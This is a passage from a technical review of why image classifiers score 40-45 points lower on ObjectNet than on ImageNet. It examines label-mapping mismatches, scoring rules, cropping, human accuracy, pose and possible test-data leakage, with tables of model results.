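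Other recent systems learn where to look. *From Local Details to Global Context* (2025) uses the attention map of another network, DINO, to choose crops for CLIP, because random crops often contain only background. *CropVLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that chooses a crop for a vision-language model answering questions about text and documents. In some of its examples, the extra crop led GPT-4.1 nano to a wrong answer. The model in *Foveated Reasoning* (2026) chooses whether to zoom. It can answer from a low-resolution image when that is enough, and zoom in twice when a question concerns two small details, such as the colours of a bird's wing and eye. These tasks differ from naming one household object, so the results can't be converted into points of ObjectNet accuracy.

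A network may not need a new crop to recognise the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined the class scores that classifiers produce for separate parts of an image before combining them into one answer. For every network, the scores at the object's location identified it more than 90% of the time, a rate close to the network's top-5 accuracy. So when a network's first answer was wrong, it had often recognised the object but ranked something else above it. But this measure relies on knowing where the object is, and a program without that information would still have to work out which part's scores to trust.

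## How does matching ObjectNet's labels to ImageNet's change the score?

Imperfect label matching probably lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on ObjectNet by about 3 or 4 points, a small part of the 40-45 point drop. This estimate comes from a rough calculation, not from a test that changed only the mapping. For nine of the 113 overlapping classes, the mapping combines several narrow ImageNet classes. For about 16 others, it uses a single ImageNet label that describes a narrower or different object, such as "espresso maker" for a French press.

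### What the mapping contains

*ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* includes the mapping as a file with one entry for each overlapping class. Of the 113 entries, 104 list a single ImageNet class and nine list two or three. In total, 125 of ImageNet's 1,000 names can be the correct answer to some ObjectNet photo. These are five of the nine entries with several names:

| ObjectNet class | ImageNet classes that count as correct | Photos |
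|---|---|---|
| Helmet | football helmet, crash helmet | 142 |
| Bicycle | mountain bike, bicycle-built-for-two | 147 |
| Chair | barber chair, folding chair, rocking chair | 220 |
| Skirt | hoopskirt, miniskirt, overskirt | 110 |
| Still camera | Polaroid camera, reflex camera | 108 |

The other four are alarm clock (analog or digital clock), pen (ballpoint, fountain pen or quill), tie (bow tie or Windsor tie) and wheel (car wheel or paddlewheel).

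The narrow ImageNet classes don't cover everything in the broad ObjectNet class. An ordinary dining chair is not a barber chair, a folding chair or a rocking chair, and a compact digital camera is neither a Polaroid nor a reflex camera. The network gets such a photo right only if it picks a listed class that doesn't quite fit. The file also leaves out at least one ImageNet class that would fit, since it doesn't count "bolo tie" as a tie.

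### Which answers count as correct

Let p(k) be the probability that the network gives to ImageNet class k, and M(c) the set of ImageNet classes that the mapping lists for ObjectNet class c. The simplest rule looks only at the network's top guess and accepts it if it belongs to M(c). A tester can also give each ObjectNet class a score of its own and let the highest score win. That score can be the highest probability in the set or the sum of the probabilities:

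s_max(c) = max p(k) over all k in M(c)

s_sum(c) = Σ p(k) over all k in M(c)

As an invented example, suppose a network is given a photo of a helmet and assigns a probability of 0.22 to "crash helmet", 0.20 to "football helmet" and 0.25 to "backpack", with the rest spread thinly over other classes. Its top guess is "backpack", which is wrong. Using the higher of the two helmet probabilities still gives the wrong answer, because 0.22 is less than 0.25. Adding the two gives helmet 0.42, which makes the answer correct.

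Taking the highest probability in each group gives the same result as checking the top guess, apart from ties, because the group containing the most probable name has the highest maximum. The sum is the better rule if the outputs are treated as probabilities. The network has put 42% on the object being some kind of helmet, and that total should count even though ImageNet splits helmets into two classes. But the sum can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the photo shows a backpack and the network gives "backpack" 0.40, the two helmet classes still add up to 0.42, so the answer becomes "helmet".

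The tester must also decide whether to allow all 1,000 ImageNet names as answers or only the 125 in the mapping. If a network's scores for a photo of a mug on a desk are 0.40 for "desk" and 0.30 for "coffee mug", its top answer is wrong when all 1,000 names are allowed. Allowing only the 125 removes "desk", because no ObjectNet class maps to it, and the top answer becomes "coffee mug", which is correct.

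Barbu and colleagues don't say in their paper which rule they used. The code in *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* takes the top guess over all 1,000 names and counts it as correct if the name occurs anywhere in the text of the mapping entry, so it accepts some names by accident. "Espresso", the drink, counts as correct for a French press because "espresso maker" contains the word. "Bow" counts for a soup bowl, and "eel" for a wheel. Networks rarely confuse objects as different as a wheel and an eel, so most of these accidental matches should hardly affect the scores. One of them is useful, because ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and the code accepts both.

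### How much the scoring rule can matter

Switching from the top guess to the sum can add correct answers only in the nine classes with several names. The other classes can only lose correct answers, because their own scores stay the same while rival classes' scores can rise. The nine classes have 1,313 of the 18,574 photos, or 7.1%. If the sum raised accuracy in these classes by 10 points, overall accuracy would rise by 0.7 points, minus any losses in the other classes. The gap would probably change by less than that, since the same rule would also help on ImageNet, such as when a network calls a folding chair a rocking chair.

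Limiting the network to the 125 names could have a larger effect, because it removes 875 possible wrong answers from every photo. Some of those answers are reasonable names for the object, but the mapping counts them as wrong. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", for example, but the mapping accepts only "laptop". Similarly, "cardigan" counts as wrong for a sweater, and "coffeepot" for a French press. Without these names, the network's next choice may well be the one the mapping accepts.

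ResNet-50 scored 7 points higher in the zoom study, where the networks apparently chose among 113 classes, than the stronger ResNet-152 did in the original test. The shorter list of classes may explain part of the difference, but image preparation and other details also differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of label matching.

If a network picks from 113 classes on ObjectNet but from 1,000 on ImageNet, the ObjectNet task is easier in that respect, and the accuracy gap between the two looks too small. A fair comparison would apply the same class restriction and pooling to ImageNet photos from the matching classes.

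### Classes with the wrong counterpart

A single ImageNet name can also be a poor match for an ObjectNet class. Barbu and colleagues single out French press, pitcher and plate as three classes on which ResNet-152's accuracy is under 5%, and the label mapping is a likely cause of the low accuracy for two of them.

A French press is a jug with a plunger and looks little like most espresso makers. The problem with "plate" is less obvious because the names are identical. In ImageNet's list of classes, "plate" comes between "menu" and "guacamole", at the start of a long run of foods, so it appears to mean a plate of food. An ObjectNet worker might instead have photographed an empty plate on a bed. ResNet-152 classified only two plates correctly, according to an appendix to *Contemplating real-world object classification*, although the class has 187 photos.

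ObjectNet's pitcher class has a proper counterpart in ImageNet, "pitcher, ewer". But ImageNet also has a "water jug" class, and that label is counted as wrong even though it is a reasonable name for many pitchers. This may explain the low score on pitchers, but the cause could equally be the unusual poses or confusion with vases.

About 15 other ObjectNet classes are matched to a single ImageNet class that is too narrow or is a different thing. The mapping accepts only "pop bottle" for a pop can, so a network that can tell cans from bottles is marked wrong. It accepts only "digital watch" for a watch, "mitten" for a winter glove, "French loaf" for a loaf of bread, "Loafer" for a men's dress shoe and "teddy bear" for a stuffed animal.

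Borji's interim AlexNet run on box crops gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost to poor label matches. The table groups the run's classes by how well their names match and averages the accuracies within each group, leaving out the one class with only three photos. The grouping is a matter of judgement, particularly for "table lamp" as the counterpart of a desk lamp.

| Match between the names | Classes | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
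|---|---|---|---|
| One name for the same object | 16 | 18.5% | 35.3% |
| Several narrower names | 3 | 15.1% | 34.3% |
| One name for a narrower or different object | 6 | 3.8% | 14.5% |

The six poorly matched classes are basket ("shopping basket"), bench ("park bench"), bread loaf, butcher's knife ("cleaver"), desk lamp and French press. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy on them was about a fifth of its accuracy on the well-matched classes. Accuracy on the three classes with several narrower names was almost as high as on the well-matched ones, which suggests that poor matches affect the score more than the choice between top guess and sum does.

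These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on ResNet-152's score. By the same judgement, 16 of the 113 classes have one poor counterpart: the six above and dress, dress shoe, plate, pop can, stuffed animal, suit jacket, sweater, watch, exercise weight and winter glove. These 16 classes have 2,536 photos, or 13.7% of the total. If ResNet-152 was also a fifth as accurate on them as on the rest, its overall accuracy of 29% means about 7% on these classes and 33% on the others. Raising its accuracy on the 16 classes to the level of the others would add about 3.5 points to the overall score.

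The estimate could easily be too high, because it attributes the whole difference to the mapping, and some of these objects may be hard to recognise anyway. AlexNet got only 1.7% of candles right, even though "candle" matches exactly, and it got no benches right, although many benches look about the same in a park or a hallway. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out near-synonyms such as "notebook computer". Even if ResNet-152 got nothing right in the 16 classes, raising their accuracy to that of the other classes would add less than 5 points to its score.

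A better label mapping should raise accuracy only on ObjectNet, whereas a box crop should also help on ImageNet. ImageNet's photos of espresso makers show espresso makers, so the poor match between the two datasets' labels doesn't lower the ImageNet score. Cropping can't fix a wrong label, so the gains from the two corrections should largely add up.

### How to measure the effect directly

The simplest test is to leave the poorly matched classes out of both datasets and see how much an ImageNet classifier's accuracy gap shrinks. This would require no new training or labels. It would be best to choose the classes by name before seeing the results, because leaving out the lowest-scoring classes would raise accuracy whatever caused their low scores.

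The script for the noise and blur experiment in *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* saves the network's top five guesses for each photo. If the result files from the main test have the same format, anyone could rescore them with a different mapping in minutes. These files would not be enough for the sum rule, however, because the saved "confidences" are not probabilities. The script divides the network's raw scores by their total without applying softmax, and some of the confidences printed in the appendix of *Contemplating real-world object classification* are in the thousands.

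A zero-shot classifier such as CLIP allows a cleaner comparison because it accepts any list of names. It can classify each photo once with ObjectNet's own 113 names and once with the 125 ImageNet names, pooled according to the mapping. The photos, the crop and the network stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the names.

The result would not carry over directly to ResNet-152. CLIP may have learned what a French press looks like from web captions, so giving it the right name lets it use that knowledge. ResNet-152 has no output for a French press under any mapping, so a tester can only decide which of its 1,000 classes are close enough. Wording also affects the comparison, since CLIP may respond differently to "hand blower" and "hair dryer" even though both name the same object.

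### Classes that are easy to confuse

Some errors come from ObjectNet classes that resemble each other. While drawing the boxes, Borji noted several groups that are often confused, including:

- T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt;
- sandal, men's dress shoe and running shoe;
- ruler, spatula, pen and match;
- bath towel, bed sheet, full-sized towel, and dishrag or hand towel.

The clothing classes are hard to match to ImageNet labels as well as hard to recognize. A dress counts as correct only if the network predicts "gown", a sweater only if it predicts "sweatshirt", and a suit jacket only if it predicts "suit". A plain summer dress crumpled on the floor doesn't look much like a gown, and the network may reasonably predict "miniskirt" instead. The five classes have 649 photos, or 3.5% of the total, so even perfect accuracy on them could not close much of the gap.

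Only some confusions within these groups should count as correct. A combination lock is often also a padlock, so both labels can be true of the same object. But a network that confuses a spatula with a ruler when the spatula lies at an odd angle has made the kind of mistake ObjectNet was designed to reveal, and merging such classes would raise the score by hiding real failures.

Some of the listed confusions can't affect an ImageNet classifier's score. Bed sheets are not among the overlapping classes, and "bath towel" and "full-sized towel" are two names for one class. The mapping file uses the first and the image folder uses the second.

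### Wrong labels

A few ObjectNet photos don't show the object named in their label. Besides the pillow and skirt mentioned earlier, Borji cites a photo labeled as a tray, but doesn't estimate how common such errors are.

The team's lenient checks could have let some incorrect photos through. Barbu and colleagues also warn that, before these checks, incorrect photos were more likely in rare classes. But they observed that workers tended to do nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, so a strange photo from a reliable worker probably does show the right object.

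If a share w of the labels is wrong and the network never matches a wrong label by luck, then

measured accuracy = (1 − w) × accuracy on correctly labelled photos.

People scored 95% in the team's preliminary trial, so w, the share of wrong labels, was at most about 5% in that trial, unless people matched some wrong labels by chance. With w = 5%, ResNet-152's 29% would correspond to 30.5% on correctly labelled photos, so wrong labels would lower its score by at most 1.5 points. The real figure is probably lower, because the team attributes the images that people consistently got wrong mainly to unusual objects and extreme viewpoints.

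### Photos with more than one right answer

A photo can have more than one correct label. *Contemplating real-world object classification* illustrates this with ImageNet photos collected by other researchers. One is labeled "desk" but also shows a monitor, a coffee mug and many other objects in ImageNet's label set. Another is labeled "picket fence", although the fence is in the background, behind a bridegroom in a suit and bow tie. A third shows an elephant with tusks, which is both an "African elephant" and a "tusker".

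ObjectNet has the same problem, and a better mapping can't solve it, because a mapping accepts the same labels for every photo in a class, while the correct labels depend on the photo. For example, some of the chairs stand next to desks, but no sensible mapping would accept "desk" for every photo of a chair.

Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this problem, and it helps little when the matching ImageNet label fits the object poorly. In the AlexNet run, allowing five guesses raised accuracy from 27.7% to 53.6% on backpacks, but only from 2.3% to 6.3% on bread loaves, whose matching label is "French loaf".

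Top-5 accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier recognizes objects. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* points out that a classifier could name all five for every turtle and always be scored as correct, without being able to tell them apart. Similarly, a network that answered "cup", "coffee mug", "measuring cup", "pitcher" and "vase" for anything that holds liquid would get credit for five ObjectNet classes.

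Multi-label accuracy deals with the problem photo by photo. People list every class that is visible in photo i, which gives a set of correct labels Y_i. If ŷ_i is the network's top guess, its accuracy over N photos is

multi-label accuracy = (1/N) × Σ_i [1 if ŷ_i is in Y_i, otherwise 0]

ImageNet already has labels of this kind. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, explains that noisy and ambiguous labels had made top-1 accuracy an insufficient measure of progress, so researchers proposed new labels and scoring methods. The best models score over 95% with these. *Contemplating real-world object classification* reported in 2021 that no such labels were available for ObjectNet.

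Using the new labels for ImageNet alone would make the gap look larger, because only the ImageNet score would rise. Both datasets need new labels. ObjectNet's score might then rise more than ImageNet's if its photos contain more nameable objects, but the evidence that they do is weak.

Multi-label scoring would also change what the test measures. If a network labelled a photo of an upside-down mug beside a laptop "laptop", it would be marked correct even if it couldn't recognise the mug. In a cluttered room, almost any sensible answer would count. The score would be a good measure of whether the network's answers are true, but a poor measure of whether it recognises objects in unusual poses. *Contemplating real-world object classification* proposes another task that avoids this problem, in which the model receives the whole photo with a box around the object it has to name. The box identifies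 the object, and the model can still use the surroundings.

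## How much of the gap remains after the corrections, and in current models?

ResNet-152 still scored about 26 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet when it received the same kind of crop and chose from the same 50 class names for both datasets. The gap in the original test was 40-45 points. The best-known version of CLIP had a gap of about 6 points, and people had none. There is less evidence for the newest models. SigLIP2, from 2025, had a gap of 21 points, but in a harder test that allowed all 1,000 ImageNet names and used whole photos.

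### Why the separate gains don't add up

As an invented example, suppose a network gets 30% of whole ObjectNet photos right. A higher-resolution input alone raises this to 36%, a box crop alone to 48%, and both together to 50%.

| Order of the corrections | Credit to resolution | Credit to the box | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution first, then box | 6 points | 14 points | 20 points |
| Box first, then resolution | 2 points | 18 points | 20 points |

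Higher resolution adds 6 points if applied before the box crop and 2 if applied after. The crop alone adds 18 points, so the separate gains sum to 24, 4 more than the network gained from both corrections together. The gains overlap because the crop also enlarges the object, so extra pixels matter less afterwards. Averaging the two orders would credit resolution with 4 points and the crop with 16, but this is only a convention for dividing the overlap.

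Label matching can overlap with cropping too. If a network labels a mug on a desk "desk", either cropping out most of the desk or removing "desk" from the allowed answers can fix the error, so testing each fix separately would count the same photo twice. Separate tests can also miss a gain. If a French press is too small to recognise, better label matching won't help until a crop makes it visible.

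A correction can also distort the gap if it is applied to only one dataset. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the group's zoom study, rescored ImageNet with a second set of labels that accepts several correct names per photo. Counting either the old or the new labels as correct raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.75% to 82.97%. ObjectNet has no such labels, so ResNet-50's score there stayed at 36.18%, and its gap grew from 39.6 to 46.8 points. CLIP's gap grew from 8.7 to 15.6 points for the same reason.

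### The closest thing to a test of all three corrections

None of the reanalyses measured cropping, object size and label matching separately on the same model and on both datasets. The viewing-time study by Mayo and colleagues comes closest, although it was designed to measure how long people need to recognise an object. The researchers took 50 photos of each of 50 shared classes from both datasets. They extended each bounding box to a square, padded it with black where the photo ended, and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. This removed most of the clutter and made the objects about equally large in both datasets. The models chose among the same 50 names for both datasets.

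| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 50.2% | 30.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 60.0% | 27.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 90.3% | 64.5% | 25.8 points |
| SWSL-ResNet-50 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 18.0 points |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | 95.1% | 82.3% | 12.8 points |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 56.8% | 14.8 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 92.1% | 85.8% | 6.3 points |

ResNet-152's gap is 14 to 19 points smaller than in the 2019 test. The separate estimates give a similar range: 5 to 15 points from cropping to boxes, which includes the effect of object size, and 3 or 4 from label matching. With about 2,400 photos per dataset, the standard error of the gap is only a little over one point.

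The match may be partly a coincidence, because the study differs from the 2019 test in other ways. The researchers used every ImageNet test photo of the 50 classes but kept an ObjectNet photo only if the object was centred and clear in the crop, which probably made the gap too small. They also picked classes that don't resemble each other, which makes both datasets easier.

Fine-tuning may have widened the gap. Every network except the CLIP models went through 90 rounds of extra training on ImageNet photos of the 50 classes, which should raise accuracy more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet. The extra training seems to have harmed at least one network. Noisy Student, a very strong network trained on some 300 million images, got only 51.2% on ObjectNet, less than an ordinary ResNet-50.

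The description of the fine-tuning also leaves open whether the networks trained on the ImageNet test photos, because it mentions photos from both the training and validation sets, and the test photos came from the validation set. If they did, their ImageNet scores are too high and the gaps too wide. This seems unlikely, since a large network usually gets nearly all its training photos right after 90 rounds, and ResNet-152 got only 90.3% of the test photos right.

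The label correction is incomplete as well. Five of the 50 names (cleaver, digital watch, dumbbell, park bench and teddy bear) are narrower than the ObjectNet classes they stand for. If ResNet-152 got every photo in these five classes wrong, its accuracy on the other 45 would be about 72%, leaving a gap of roughly 19 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because on a list of 50 dissimilar names, "park bench" is still the obvious choice for a bench in a hallway.

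More training data narrows the gap. SWSL-ResNet-50 has the same design as ResNet-50 but was trained on many images outside ImageNet, and its gap is 9 points smaller. EfficientNet-L's gap fell from 33.1 to 22.7 points when its initial training used the full ImageNet dataset instead of the 1,000-class version.

A small gap does not always mean better recognition. CLIP's ResNet-50 has about half the gap of the standard ResNet-50 but is less accurate on both datasets. It was not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score is lower. CLIP ViT-L/14, by contrast, has both a small gap and one of the highest ObjectNet scores in the study.

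### How well people recognise the photos

A perfect score on ObjectNet may be out of reach if some objects are unrecognisable. The first estimate of the ceiling came from a preliminary trial by Barbu and colleagues, in which seven annotators reached 95%. *Contemplating real-world object classification* argues that listing the objects in a whole scene, as the annotators did, is a different task from recognising a single isolated object, which the networks had to do with box crops.

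Mayo and colleagues gave people a task much closer to the networks' own. Each photo appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern followed to stop the viewer from processing the image further, and the viewer then clicked on one of the 50 names. Seven people saw each photo at each duration, and 2,647 online workers gave 200,382 usable answers.

With 10 seconds to look, the online workers were right about 90% of the time and laboratory volunteers nearly 100% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference to distraction at home. The laboratory sample was small, with 12 volunteers and 200 photos, half of them from ObjectNet. Three people saw each photo at each duration, which makes about 300 answers on ObjectNet photos at 10 seconds. Even if all of those answers were correct, the true error rate could still be 1% or somewhat more.

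Borji, however, looked at thousands of the photos while drawing boxes around the objects, and wrote that many are hard even for people. The examples include a tennis racket, a shovel and a tray that are extremely difficult to make out, a hammer in shadow, and a fan that is hard to recognize because it is spinning. Borji also printed 18 boxed objects as a puzzle for readers, including a skirt, a vase and a vacuum cleaner.

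The two accounts are compatible. Borji chose these examples because they are hard, and didn't estimate how common such photos are. Mayo and colleagues chose clear photos, gave people a list of names, and later removed photos that proved unrecognisable or mislabelled. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore near-perfect for clear photos and probably closer to 95% for the full dataset. Unrecognisable objects could explain at most about 5 points of the gap.

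The flashes also show how hard each photo is, measured by its minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly. The two datasets had very similar distributions of difficulty, though this may be partly because the ObjectNet photos were selected for clarity. The table shows the models' accuracy on photos grouped by minimum viewing time.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-152, ImageNet | ResNet-152, ObjectNet | CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14, ObjectNet |
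|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 93.8% | 85.5% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 50 ms | 96.4% | 83.8% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| 100 ms | 93.7% | 68.7% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| 150 ms | 86.8% | 60.4% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| 250 ms | 78.5% | 46.0% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 72.7% | 30.7% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

ResNet-152 does worse on ObjectNet within every row, so ObjectNet's larger share of photos that anyone would struggle with doesn't fully explain the gap. The gap is 8 points on the easiest photos and 42 on the hardest. The 8-point figure is uncertain by about 4 points, because the percentages imply that only about 117 ObjectNet photos are in that group, but the trend is too strong to be chance. CLIP's accuracy also falls on photos that people need longer to recognise, but it falls on both datasets, and its gap stays below 10 points in every row.

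### Photos that CLIP misses in all 324 crops

CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 93.13% of ObjectNet photos in at least one of the 324 crops in the zoom study. The remaining 6.87% would be about 1,280 photos if the researchers tested all the overlapping classes. Taesiri and colleagues combined these photos with others that CLIP had missed in every crop, taken from other datasets, to create ImageNet-Hard.

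The first author flagged 3,133 of the 13,630 candidate photos as having ambiguous labels, and student annotators checked them. The researchers removed the 2,280 that did not get near-unanimous approval. They then dropped another 370 photos from pairs of classes that are practically the same, such as tub and bathtub, which left 10,980.

Even after this cleaning, they estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong. They give this rate only for the whole collection, not for the ObjectNet photos, so it can't be used to correct the 6.87%. It does suggest that some of the photos CLIP never gets right are mislabeled, so a model that identified the object correctly would be marked wrong.

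EfficientNet-L2, which takes an 800-pixel input, got 39.0% of the collection right in a single attempt, while AlexNet got 7.34% and CLIP got 1.86%. The researchers selected the photos based on CLIP's mistakes, so CLIP's score has to be close to zero. The collection therefore can't fairly rank CLIP against other networks, and AlexNet's higher score doesn't make it the better model.

The networks with larger inputs tended to do better, possibly because a 224-pixel input loses small details in these photos. Taesiri and colleagues tested a related idea by enlarging every photo with GigaGAN, a program that generates sharp-looking detail. Accuracy fell for every network they list, to 28.42% for EfficientNet-L2. But GigaGAN invents detail instead of recovering it, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from real extra pixels.

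They also used the language model GPT-3.5-turbo to judge whether each wrong answer from EfficientNet-L2 was related to the correct one, as "barrel" is to "bucket". It judged 60.6% of the errors to be unrelated, so mix-ups between similar classes are a minority. But the language model was given only the two names, not the photo. If the correct answer was "mug" and EfficientNet-L2 named a laptop next to the mug, the error would also count as unrelated, even though the photo does show a laptop.

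### Is the remainder due to pose?

None of these studies broke down accuracy by rotation or viewpoint after cropping ObjectNet photos. Borji reported accuracy on boxes by class, and Mayo and colleagues reported it by viewing time. The assigned poses and Borji's boxes are available, so anyone could combine them. If ResNet-152 were much more accurate on cropped photos of upright mugs than on cropped photos of upside-down ones, neither clutter nor object size would be a likely explanation.

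The strongest evidence that a gap remains comes from images outside ObjectNet. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* reports that four of five leading networks recognised all 51 test objects when they were upright, and the fifth missed one. People got 98.0%. When the objects were in unusual poses, people with unlimited time clearly outperformed the networks. Unfamiliarity with the objects can't explain the networks' errors, since they could recognise them upright. Some of the rotations were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, which may have made the test unfairly hard for networks in general. People did equally well on those rotations and on the ones EfficientNet had got right. More training data appears to help with pose, as it does with ObjectNet. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual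 poses* describes two networks, Noisy Student and SWAG, as "quite robust to unusual poses". SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, was still one of the five networks that people outperformed.

Pose is therefore a plausible cause of much of the remaining gap, but its share is unknown. The square crops also leave some background around the object, and ObjectNet's objects may differ from ImageNet's in lighting, in how much a hand covers them, or in how typical they are of their class.

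### Scores of newer models

SigLIP2 is the newest model with scores on both datasets in these reanalyses. Its gap on whole photos was 21.4 points in the detector experiment by Janouskova and colleagues, compared with 6.3 points for CLIP in the viewing-time study. SigLIP2 is not necessarily worse than CLIP, because the tests differed. SigLIP2 chose among 1,000 names instead of 50, so it could lose points for calling a laptop a "notebook computer". Its ObjectNet photos included cluttered and unclear ones. A plain centre crop might also have raised its score, as it did for the small ConvNeXt network.

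The recent studies of Claude, Gemini and Qwen models measured other abilities. Given their progress on small objects, an ObjectNet score close to the human level would not be surprising. The test by Mayo and colleagues would be a good way to find out, because a tester could give a model the same crops and the same list of 50 names, then compare its answers directly with people's.

### When a model scores higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet

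A model can score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet if it has fewer answers to choose from, even when it is worse at recognising ObjectNet's objects. CLIP ViT-L/14 got 85.8% on ObjectNet in the viewing-time study, where it chose from 50 names, and 75.03% on ImageNet in the zoom study, where it chose from 1,000. When it chose from the same 50 names on cropped ImageNet photos, it got 92.1%, about 6 points higher than on ObjectNet.

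The usual ObjectNet test for zero-shot classifiers has a milder form of the same problem if they choose from 113 names there and from 1,000 on ImageNet. The shorter list raises the accuracy of random guessing from 0.1% to 0.9%, but it helps more by leaving out many of the hardest choices. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, for example, while the classes it shares with ObjectNet are household objects, most of which look quite different from each other.

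Label problems also lower ImageNet scores. Accepting additional correct names raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 7 points, so a model can lose that much for answers that are arguably right. A strong model could therefore score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet simply because fewer of ObjectNet's labels are disputed.

A published pair of ImageNet and ObjectNet scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the developers state which labels the model could choose from and how they cropped the photos.

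### Could newer models have trained on the test photos?

ObjectNet has been public since 2019, so any collection of web images made since then could contain copies of its photos. Barbu and colleagues mention a similar case in which researchers found photos from a well-known bird dataset in ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results.

The red border around each ObjectNet photo helps outsiders find copies in training data only if they can search that data, which they can't do with a private collection such as JFT-300M. They would also miss any copy saved after a tester removed the border. Training on a photo without its label would probably help a model less than training on one whose caption names the object.

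Leakage would have to be extensive to explain a large improvement. If a share s of the photos leaked and the model got all of those right, its measured accuracy would be

s + (1 − s) × accuracy on the other photos.

If 1% of the photos leaked, a model with 60% accuracy on unseen photos would gain 0.4 points. A quarter of the photos would have to leak for its accuracy to reach 70%.

Test photos that leaked into training data could also make the gap look larger. ImageNet's photos came from the web, so they are at least as likely as ObjectNet's to appear in web-scale training data. If a model was trained on more of ImageNet's test photos than of ObjectNet's, its ImageNet score rises more.

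Developers with access to the training data could search it for near-copies of ObjectNet photos and score the model again without the photos that match. Everyone else would need new photos taken after the model's training ended, since these could not have been in its training data. Barbu and colleagues designed their collection system so that they could replace ObjectNet regularly.
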